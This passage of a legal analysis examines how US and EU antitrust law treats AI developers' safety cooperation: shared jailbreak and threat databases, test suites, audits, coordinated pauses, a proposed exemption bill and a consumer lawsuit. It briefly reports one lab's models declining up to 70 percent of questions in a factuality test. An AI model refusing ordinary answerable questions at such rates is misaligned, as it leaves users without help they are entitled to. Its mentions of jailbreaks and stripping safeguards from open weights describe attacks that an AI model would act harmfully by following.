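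The Court of Justice developed the first route in *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar prohibited lawyers from forming full partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this limited competition, since some clients would have liked both services from one firm. It still upheld the rule because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. An American court could hardly have reasoned this way after *Professional Engineers*.

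*Meca-Medina* (2006) extended the approach to sport. Two long-distance swimmers challenged the anti-doping rules that had led to their two-year bans. The Court of Justice asked whether the rules had a legitimate aim, whether the restriction was inherent in pursuing that aim, and whether it went further than necessary. The Court accepted fair competition and athletes' health as legitimate aims, and found that the swimmers had not shown that the drug threshold or the penalties were excessive. This is perhaps the closest European parallel to an AI access rule, because a private body excluded people from a market partly to protect health.

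A safety argument can also fail on its merits under the European test. *API* (2014) concerned minimum charges for road haulage in Italy, set by a body made up mainly of representatives of hauliers and their customers. The Italian government said the charges stopped hauliers from cutting prices at the expense of road safety. This closely resembled the engineers' argument, but the Court of Justice accepted road safety as a legitimate aim and examined whether minimum charges served it. It found that the charges did little to improve safety, and that vehicle inspections and limits on working hours were more effective.

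In December 2023 the Court of Justice set firmer limits on the *Wouters* approach in two judgments about sport. The International Skating Union threatened skaters with severe bans, at one time for life, if they took part in events it had not authorised. FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football, claimed similar control over the Superleague, a proposed competition for leading clubs. All three bodies ran their own competitions, so they were deciding whether potential rivals could enter the market.

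The Court held that a public aim cannot take a rule outside Article 101(1) if the rule's object is to restrict competition. Judges determine that object from the rule's content, context and purpose. A body with this kind of power over competitors needs criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and the sports bodies' criteria did not meet that standard. The following month, the Court also refused to apply *Wouters* to minimum fees that a Bulgarian lawyers' association had set.

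An AI consortium would resemble the skating union if its members sold models and also decided which rival models were safe enough. It might be unable to use the *Wouters* approach. The Dutch bar had legal authority to regulate lawyers, and the sports bodies governed their sports, but a group of AI companies may have no recognised role beyond the one it gives itself.

### Exemptions, standards and data pools in Europe

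If a rule falls inside Article 101(1), the companies can still rely on Article 101(3) by proving that

- their agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress,
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit,
- the restrictions are indispensable, and
- the agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has sometimes counted benefits to people outside the market. In 1999 it approved an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines. Buyers would also recover that cost through lower electricity bills, so the justification did not depend only on benefits to people outside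 the market.

The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation among competitors are more cautious. In the chapter on sustainability agreements, the Commission counts benefits to society only to the extent that the affected customers share in them, and requires that those customers be no worse off overall. The 30-day rule would fail on the earlier figures, because customers would lose $60 million and gain $25 million. If enough people used AI models that customers would suffer 20 percent of the damage from an attack, they would gain $100 million and the rule could pass. It is uncertain whether the Commission would apply this guidance to AI safety.

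The Guidelines are more lenient towards technical standards. An agreement on a standard normally falls outside Article 101(1) if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and firms can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An AI consortium could publish a safety test this way with little risk. If it made passing the test a condition of access to something valuable, compliance would no longer be clearly voluntary and the consortium would need a fuller defence. The Commission regards pressuring others not to sell products that fail a standard as restrictive by object, and that would cover the behaviour Radiant alleged.

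The Commission's main concerns about data pools are that members may learn enough about each other's plans to stop competing, and that firms outside the pool may be at a serious disadvantage if the data is important. The Court of Justice dealt with both in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a Spanish register of borrowers' credit histories. It was willing to accept the register if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another in the data, and access was non-discriminatory in law and in practice. AI developers may find the condition on market concentration hardest to meet, because only a few companies train frontier models.

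### Which law is more open

EU law is more open to a safety condition in principle, though it demands more proof that the rule is necessary.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Can safety outweigh lost competition? | No, the rule must also help competition | Sometimes, under *Wouters* or Article 101(3) |
| Do benefits to strangers count? | Not on their own | Possibly under *Wouters*; under the 2023 Guidelines, only if customers share them |
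| How closely must the rule fit its aim? | No substantially milder rule would bring the same competitive benefit | It goes no further than necessary |
| Who proves that there is no milder rule? | The plaintiff must prove that there is one | Under Article 101(3), the defendant |

The 30-day rule shows the difference between US and EU law most clearly when the group has market power and the rule mainly protects third parties. A US court would probably reject the rule. An EU court might uphold it if an independent body with a recognised public role applied published criteria to every developer and kept the delay as short as possible. It would probably reject the rule if the five developers themselves decided which competitors had to wait.

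Neither system is likely to accept an agreement on prices on the grounds that low prices make firms careless. US courts would refuse to consider the safety argument, and EU courts would require the companies to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3), which price agreements rarely do. A consortium whose members sell the same models in both markets has to satisfy both sets of rules, so a favourable European ruling would not let it apply the 30-day delay in the United States.

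## What AI developers share, and five access rules tested

As far as public reports show, no AI consortium enforces anything like the 30-day delay. As of December 2026, the leading developers exchange confidential warnings, help pay for safety research, and have tested each other's models. Three of them also plan to create a standards body.

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in September 2024, asks an applicant to

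- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale,
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and support outside testing and research, and
- take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

The demand for guidelines and review processes is a conduct condition that covers a firm's whole business. Most of it is more precise than Realty Multi-List's "business reputation" requirement, because an outsider can check whether a firm has published guidelines. But the Forum also looks for "a proven commitment to AI safety", which leaves more to the decision-maker's judgement. The capability requirement changes over time, because Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms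 others on benchmarks or on assessments of dangerous abilities. A firm could therefore qualify one year and fall short the next.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of this information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); attempts to gain unauthorised access to models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that members may use what they receive only for nine kinds of safety and security work, such as improving safeguards or designing tests.

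In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop datasets for testing models. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how valuable the exchange is. Some of what members share reaches the public in other forms. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, testified in June that it publishes safety practices on its website and keeps a private channel for vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. The Forum plans to let other frontier developers join the exchange without becoming members.

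In April 2026 the exchange took on a more commercial use. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The Forum's published categories do not name copying, although unauthorised access could cover it. According to ICLE, a research group that wrote to the US antitrust agencies about their planned guidance, the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other. Some lawyers are less worried, including Miller, who argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

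### Joint tests and a planned standards body

Felstead describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's publicly available models in 2025. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model was at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. The exercise gave each company an outside assessment of its models, but it did not create a resource that anyone could withhold from a third developer.

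The planned standards body could do that. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was developing the body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the companies had not said how it would enforce its standards.

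Membership was also undecided. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would make it harder for such developers to compete.

### A developer's own model

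Suppose Anthropic suspends a customer for breaking its terms of service by copying a model. Anthropic is acting alone, so only Section 2 applies, as in *Trinko*.

An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to suspend the same customer would fall under Section 1 and could amount to a group boycott. Exchanging warnings is less risky if each company investigates and decides for itself, but the purpose would still matter. Stopping a customer from breaking a contract is legitimate, but the customer here is a competitor, and copying costs the developers sales. A court might therefore examine a joint ban more sceptically than a shared warning about a bomb-making jailbreak.

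### Would exclusion hurt anyone yet?

Exclusion from the Forum probably does little competitive damage today. SpaceXAI is not a member, yet it was prominent enough that consumers sued it along with three Forum members over an alleged agreement to slow AI, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. The Chinese developers whose copying worries American companies also compete without being members. Unlike a broker cut off from Alder's database, a developer without the Forum's warnings can still train and sell a model.

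A small developer may lose more than SpaceXAI does, because it has fewer security staff to find flaws on its own. Nobody outside the Forum can measure that loss. Felstead noted in 2025 that the public knew very little about how the exchange worked.

Losing access to a shared resource would do more harm if customers began to rely on that resource. Wren, an invented start-up, has $20 million in annual revenue. If losing access to shared warnings means spending another $200,000 on security, Wren loses 1 percent of its revenue. If hospitals provide 60 percent of its sales and will buy only models that have passed a consortium's test, losing access to the test could lose it $12 million in sales. The $200,000 loss is too small to make Wren follow an expensive safety rule. The threat of losing $12 million would probably make it comply, but would also help it prove in court that the consortium had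 market power.

### Where AI differs from brokerage

**There are few firms.** Realcomp had about 14,000 members and the Forum has six. Violations are easier to notice in a small group, but every expulsion is a serious loss for the members who remain. Anonymity is also harder to preserve. If two developers report 90 incidents in total, the one that reported 30 knows that its competitor reported 60. Some AI bodies are much larger. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which works on open standards for AI programs that act on a user's behalf, reached 305 members in its first year. Wide adoption makes a technical standard more useful, whereas developers sharing jailbreaks have reasons to keep their group small.

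**The technology changes quickly.** Realcomp adopted its website policy in 2001 and lost its appeal in 2011. A developer that won admission to a test suite after ten years, or even two, would find the suite obsolete. A consortium therefore needs a fast outside appeal more than a listing service does. Its rules should also have expiry dates, because a threshold that identifies the most dangerous models this year may cover ordinary ones next year.

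**Much of the information AI developers share has to stay secret.** A jailbreak or a test question can lose its value, or do harm, once it spreads, whereas brokers pool listings because they want people to see them. The need for secrecy gives an AI consortium better reasons to limit access than a listing service has, but it also makes those reasons harder for a rejected firm or a judge to check.

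**Exclusion can hurt outsiders.** Expelling a broker from a listing service hurts the broker and its clients, but if a consortium stops warning a careless developer about new attacks, the developer's model becomes easier to misuse, which can hurt people with no connection to the developer. A consortium would do better to keep sharing safety information and penalize the developer by withholding something else, such as a certificate or a seat on its committees.

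### Five invented rules

Suppose five developers with 80 percent of sales run a consortium, Wren wants to use its resources, and customers have come to depend on those resources. Without that dependence, Wren would struggle to show substantial harm. No US court appears to have ruled on an AI access rule of this kind, so the ratings below are based on analogy with the listing cases.

| Access rule | Closest listing-service dispute | Antitrust risk in the US |
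|---|---|---|
| A test suite is open to every developer, keeps its questions secret and reports results in a common form | First Multiple's settlement | Low |
| A threat database admits firms that publish a safety framework and report incidents | Clear Cooperation for the reports, *Thompson* for the framework | Low for the reports, moderate for the framework |
| Hazardous biological data goes only to firms that pass an outside security audit | *Realty Multi-List* | Low to moderate |
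| The consortium excludes firms that release open model weights | *Realcomp* | High |
| Members must delay training or release, and refuse to deal with firms that do not | *Burnett* for the delay, MRED's cut-off of Zillow for the refusal | Very high |

### A test suite open to every developer

The suite works only if its questions stay secret. Suppose it has 200 questions about making a dangerous virus, and a model can answer 60 percent of them. A developer that has obtained 100 of the questions could train the model to refuse only those. The model would then answer 60 of the other 100 and score 30 percent overall, making it look less dangerous than it is. A common format for reporting results is just as easy to justify. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests in 2025, which made their findings hard to compare.

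Secrecy and a common form are therefore ancillary, much like a listing service's duty to enter accurate details. Open admission also removes most of the danger of a boycott. The terms resemble those of First Multiple's settlement.

Wren would probably complain about the founders' position inside the suite. If the founders' employees wrote the questions, the founders can prepare their models for those questions and Wren cannot. The founders might also see Wren's scores before it releases a model, and learn what it plans to release and when. The 2025 exercise avoided this problem by covering only released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks this limit may reflect fear of regulators. But testing only after release loses much of the benefit, because the public is already using the model by then.

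The consortium can keep the benefit by having outsiders write and hold the questions. As a partial precedent, Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says that the Forum helped allocate more than $10 million for safety research through a separate fund, including for a test of what models know about virology. An outside tester could give each developer only its own results before release, and publish retired questions so that others can check their quality.

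The suite's operator should charge everyone cost-based fees, give founders no priority in the queue, and let a developer ask a second tester to repeat a disputed test. With those safeguards, the risk is low. ICLE has asked the agencies to confirm favourable treatment for safety standards that stay open and non-discriminatory, and this rule would fit that description.

### A threat database with two conditions

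The duty to report incidents is the easier condition to defend because, like Clear Cooperation, it keeps the database supplied. Members should stay free to send the same reports to a competing database, or the consortium may face a suit like PLS.com's.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Whether Wren has published one has no obvious effect on the quality of its incident reports. Requiring a framework resembles the Realtor membership requirement in *Thompson*, whose aims the listing service could have met through its own rules. An AI consortium could argue that a framework shows a firm has people who will act on warnings and keep them secure. But a signed confidentiality agreement and a named security officer would show that more directly.

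Excluding Wren could also make the public less safe. If a new jailbreak works on most models and nobody warns Wren, its model will stay vulnerable for longer. Under a milder rule, the consortium would send urgent warnings to any developer that agrees to keep them confidential and use them only for safety, as Forum members do. It could reserve detailed reports and discussion for firms that contribute. In *Northwest* the Supreme Court warned that worse terms can be as harmful as exclusion, so the warnings would have to contain enough detail for Wren to fix the flaw.

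The consortium must also define an incident. A definition such as "a serious safety problem" would let members treat Wren's mistake as an incident and their own as a minor error. "Any case in which a model gave a user working instructions for a listed weapon" would be harder to apply unevenly. The Forum recommends concrete thresholds in its 2026 brief, partly because firms interpret vague definitions differently. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers formal reporting duties. This suggests that the consortium should at first correct a late report privately, and reserve suspension for firms that hide incidents.

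Reports should leave out prices, release dates and customers' plans. A jailbreak report, for example, does not need to reveal when the affected model's successor will go on sale. ICLE describes a useful comparison in the Justice Department's case over RealPage, whose software recommended apartment rents. The proposed settlement would let landlords use their own data and public data but not their competitors' private data.

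Staff who do not work for any member should decide whether Wren meets the conditions. They should check only that its framework covers a published list of subjects, not whether its policies are good. Wren should receive written reasons and time to correct any gap. The framework condition carries a modest risk if it is run this way, and a considerably higher one if the founders decide whose framework is adequate.

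### Hazardous data behind a security audit

Suppose the consortium holds laboratory results that show which changes make a virus spread more easily. Developers could use the data to test models or to train filters that catch dangerous answers, but someone who stole it could use it to design a weapon.

A new member makes a listing database more useful, but each new copy of the AI consortium's data creates another chance of theft. If every holder has an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 6 percent with six holders and 18 percent with twenty. The consortium therefore has a reason to be selective about members that Realty Multi-List did not have.

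*Realty Multi-List* still provides the best argument for the audit, because developers, like brokers, need some protection from each other before they will share. The rule protects the shared resource itself, so the consortium can defend it without the broad safety argument that failed in *Professional Engineers*. An outsider can also verify an audit done against a published standard, just as it can verify a broker's licence.

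The main harm is cost. A $500,000 audit would cost Wren 2.5 percent of its revenue, but would cost a founder with $5 billion in revenue only 0.01 percent. Requiring one particular auditor would increase the harm, as the FTC's blood-monitoring case suggests. The founders could do similar harm indirectly by controlling which auditors qualify, a power the planned standards body might have. Auditors may also be scarce for a while. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

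For many purposes a firm does not need a copy of the data. A custodian could keep the only copy, send test questions to Wren's model over a secure connection, and return a score. Wren would then not have to pass an audit for data it never held. It would still need the data itself to train a filter. A court might therefore accept the audit requirement for firms that want a copy but reject it for firms that only want a test.

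The founders must pass the same audit as everyone else. A firm that fails should get a written list of the problems, a prompt second audit and a review by someone outside the consortium. The consortium can do all this without publishing the firm's security weaknesses. With several auditors available and a testing service for firms without a copy, the antitrust risk is low. It becomes moderate if the audit extends beyond how Wren stores data to how it releases models.

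### Excluding firms that release open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, change it, and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. This makes open models, whose weights are published, a safety concern, but they also give customers a cheaper option because customers can use them without paying the developer for each answer. A consortium of companies that mostly sell access to closed models therefore has a commercial reason to dislike open ones.

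Realcomp's members had a similar reason to dislike flat-fee listings, and Realcomp hid those listings regardless of their quality. This rule is harsher, because Realcomp still let discount brokers join. If Wren releases open weights and loses access to the threat database and the test suite, its model will be less secure and it may also lose its hospital customers. Companies that build products on Wren's model would suffer too.

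The justification depends on the resource. Suppose Wren trains an open model on the hazardous virus data. Anyone who downloads the model might be able to extract some of that information, so publishing the weights could amount to publishing the data. This supports a rule against training open models on the data, but not a rule barring Wren from a list of jailbreaks or from testing its models before release. Such testing is especially valuable for open models because developers can't withdraw them once they are published.

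A good, less restrictive alternative would regulate models instead of companies. The tester could remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as a malicious user might, and report how dangerous the model is without them. Every member would also promise not to use restricted data in a model whose weights it publishes. These measures would address the hazard and let Wren keep its way of doing business.

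The consortium would struggle to consistently enforce a ban on companies that release model weights. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all released the weights of some models, so a ban without exemptions would exclude at least four of the Forum's six members. The founders would probably exempt small or old models, and a court would look closely at where they drew the line. If the exemption covered every founder's models but narrowly excluded Wren's, the safety explanation would lose most of its credibility.

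Procedure can help with a narrower rule, for example by letting outside experts decide whether a particular model exposes restricted data. It does little for a blanket ban, because Wren openly releases its weights and a fair hearing would only confirm that. The risk is high for the test suite and the threat database, but a limit on publishing models trained on hazardous data would be much safer.

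### Delay, and refuse to deal with anyone who does not

The last rule combines a limit on output with a boycott. Members must delay training or release when a model shows a dangerous ability, and must not do business with a developer that does not. Among the listing-service cases, *Burnett* is the clearest warning about the delay, because agreements to limit output are normally per se illegal, like price fixing.

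Felstead examines Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pauses, in which one developer's failed test leads others to stop similar work until they have adequate precautions. His assessment depends on how the pause comes about.

| How developers come to pause | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with no agreement | Little concern |
| They sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable risk of per se treatment |
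| Each hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, even another developer's | May still work as a joint limit on output, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires it | No violation |

He also notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought ordinary antitrust analysis could deal with real safety cooperation, though one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A court might therefore examine the delay's effects instead of condemning it automatically, but the consortium would still have to show that the delay benefits competition.

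The refusal to deal makes the rule much harder to defend. MRED withheld its own listings from Zillow, but this rule would restrict trade unrelated to the shared resource. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power that other developers use to train and run their models. If Wren gets 70 percent of its computing from members of the consortium and declines to delay a release, losing that supply could close the company, even if its model had passed every test. The threat would certainly make most firms comply, but it would also resemble the boycotts that courts can still condemn as per se illegal after *Northwest*.

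No procedure would fix this version, because even with a hearing or an independent auditor, rivals would still have agreed in advance to stop supplying Wren. The political climate is also unfavorable. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's criticism of developers' requests for legal permission to slow down together.

The developers could keep much of the safety benefit without the boycott. Each could publish its own conditions for pausing and follow them whatever its competitors did. An outside tester could publish failures promptly, and each cloud provider could decide for itself whether to host a model that had failed. Some developers would carry on regardless, and if that is too dangerous, the pause has to come from government. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, under which a federal body could require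 developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If it became law, Wren and the founders would have to obey the same limit without needing to agree on it with a competitor.

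## Legal protection for AI safety cooperation and the dispute over an exemption

A consortium that wants legal protection today has to rely on measures that Congress and the antitrust agencies designed for other purposes. Most of them reduce either the cost of losing a lawsuit or the chance that the government will sue. In 2026, AI companies asked for more protection. The resulting dispute is mainly about slowing AI development, but its outcome could also affect access rules.

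### Asking the government first

A consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC issues advisory opinions for the same purpose. ICLE describes a 2020 letter about Avanci, a platform that licenses many companies' 5G patents together. The department thought the platform was unlikely to harm competition, and a key safeguard was that patent owners could still license their patents separately. An AI consortium that left its members free to support competing projects could point to a similar safeguard.

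Reviews often take months, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers that too slow for urgent risks. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised senators on a bill to protect AI security cooperation. Delay is a serious problem for two companies that have just found the same flaw in their models, but it matters less for an access rule, because a consortium can request a review once and then apply the rule for years.

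A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Wren, the start-up in the earlier examples, could still sue over the conditions for joining a threat database even if the department had approved them.

### Lower damages for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures two main advantages. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the agencies owes a successful plaintiff only actual damages. Suppose Wren proves that exclusion from a joint test suite cost it $10 million. Wren would normally recover triple that amount, $30 million, but would recover only $10 million if the consortium had notified the agencies. The Act does not make the exclusion lawful, and a court could still order the consortium to admit Wren.

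A shared test suite fits the Act fairly well. Felstead notes that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, so it is a poor basis for a rule about a developer's whole business.

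Just Security argues that the notification process will seldom help AI developers because their researchers need to cooperate quickly, without formal contracts. This is a good objection when an engineer wants to phone a competitor about a new attack. But a standing consortium already has written rules and members, so it could notify the agencies more easily.

Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004. A body qualifies if it develops voluntary standards by consensus, through an open, balanced procedure that allows appeals. The Act protects the body when it writes a standard or checks whether products meet it, but this protection does not extend to the companies that take part. If the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning met these conditions, it could limit its own damages, but the three companies would still risk triple damages. A standard that controls access might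 also fail to count as voluntary, as it might under the EU guidelines.

### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting some conduct from antitrust law altogether. It lets companies exchange signs of cyber threats, and ways to defend against them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Justice Department and the FTC had said in April 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of this information. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the exemption in December 2015.

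The law probably protects two AI developers that exchange the network addresses of hackers trying to steal a model. It is much less likely to cover sharing a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a virus, since nobody has broken into a system. Felstead sees some merit in applying the existing wording to AI safety research but would prefer Congress to settle the matter. According to Just Security, the law is too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover today's AI risks. The law also does not permit boycotts, so a consortium could not rely on it to defend expelling a competitor.

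The law's future is uncertain too. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were among the obstacles to long-term renewal. A bill then before Congress would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035. A consortium should therefore check that the exemption is still in force before relying on it.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors. Under the guidelines' safe harbour, the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if the participants had no more than 20 percent of any affected market. The safe harbour did not cover agreements that are illegal per se, nor did it bind courts or private plaintiffs.

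The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the commission's chair, dissented. He says the withdrawal left millions of businesses without guidance.

On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidance on competitor collaborations, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). In its announcement, the FTC asks which topics need guidance and suggests "conditional dealing with competitors", of which an access rule is a clear example. The inquiry also covers information and data sharing, which many AI consortia would do.

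The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on the update in July, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December. Restoring the old safe harbour alone would do little for the leading developers. Three start-ups with a combined 12 percent of the market would qualify, but the five developers in the earlier examples have 80 percent. ICLE wants a higher limit of 25 percent for joint research, which those five would also exceed. The leading developers would gain more from guidance on which conditions a powerful group may impose.

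### A bill to protect sharing and delay

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The bill covers security risks such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft of models by China or other listed countries. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

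- **Sharing.** Companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith.
- **Delay.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go.

In both cases, the companies would have to prove in court that their exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk. The bill defines a purpose as exclusive when no more than an insubstantial part of it is for anything else. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes.

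The companies would have to notify the department before a delay but would not need its approval. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so Wren might not learn what its competitors had agreed. The department could seek a court order against the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their plan would probably increase security risks overall.

The bill's treatment of boycotts matters most for access rules. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts, along with price fixing and other abuses. But the bill's text says only that the sharing provision does not permit boycotts, and it has no matching sentence for the delay provision. A consortium might argue that cutting off a developer that refuses to pause is part of a protected delay. The exclusive-purpose requirement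 would make that argument harder to win, but Congress could prevent the dispute by applying the boycott sentence to both provisions.

The same senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. The version of 13 July in the Congressional Record (2026) protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The bill they introduced ten days later also protects the agreement to delay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. No such exemption appears to have become law.

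### Amodei's request and OpenAI's reply

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that might one day design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown, warning that within as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet.

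Amodei wrote that the government could help by mediating, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes these events, which soon became evidence in court.

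Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei described a narrow waiver, but Law360 reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They argue that paying subscribers get worse products if competitors stop racing to improve them.

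The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, OpenAI's response as acceptance, and Lehane's statement as confirmation. They also argue that a company that asks for a waiver must know its plan is legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they may not need to, since the Supreme Court refused in *Professional Engineers* to accept public safety as a justification for reducing competition.

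The weakest part of the case is the allegation that the companies made an agreement. A plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and companies can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. Working together for several weeks could mean planning a slowdown, but it could also mean exchanging test methods or designing a standards body. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait, but he did not say what it would do. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses that would settle whether there was an agreement.

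Amodei's request for a waiver is also ambiguous evidence. It may show that he expected legal trouble, but he may have asked before any coordination began. Antitrust law protects efforts to persuade the government, but not private agreements made alongside them.

Harm would be hard to measure even if the plaintiffs proved an agreement. A subscriber who pays $20 a month might claim that the service should have improved sooner, for example. The plaintiffs would then need evidence of what the companies would otherwise have released, when, and how much more it would have been worth. If a court treated the agreement as illegal per se, the plaintiffs would not have to prove harm to the whole market, but they would still have to show their own losses to recover damages.

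As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on the complaint. The case could fail on the ground that there was no agreement, which would leave open whether an actual agreement would be lawful.

### Why slowing down together is different

An agreement on pace limits what its members sell. Suppose five developers each release two models a year and agree to release only one each. Customers get five new models instead of ten, even if nobody excludes Wren from anything. Such a limit risks being condemned under the per se rule, and the obvious plaintiffs would be customers like those who sued in *Buist*.

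An access rule may have no effect on output. If the same developers require a security audit before sharing hazardous data, each can still release as many models as it likes. The main danger is that the audit keeps out a competitor such as Wren. A court could correct that by ordering the group to admit it.

An agreement on pace would work the same way if it were called an access rule. If members lose access to the data when they release more than one model a year, the rule still limits output, and the threat of losing access helps enforce the limit. Most sensible access rules would therefore not need an exemption for slowing down, and a court could allow the audit without accepting the slowdown.

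### The case for a statute

Felstead argues that companies will avoid useful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit, even one they might win. A company's lawyers have to consider triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, whatever the federal agencies think. He also points out that a pause works only if developers commit to it, verify that others have stopped and punish those that have not. These steps would all help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

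He has suggested two ways to write a safe harbour. Congress could amend the research statute to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. It could instead create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the cybersecurity law. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants conditions that would stop ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law ordering developers to stop at specified danger levels, but that it is the least likely in the near term.

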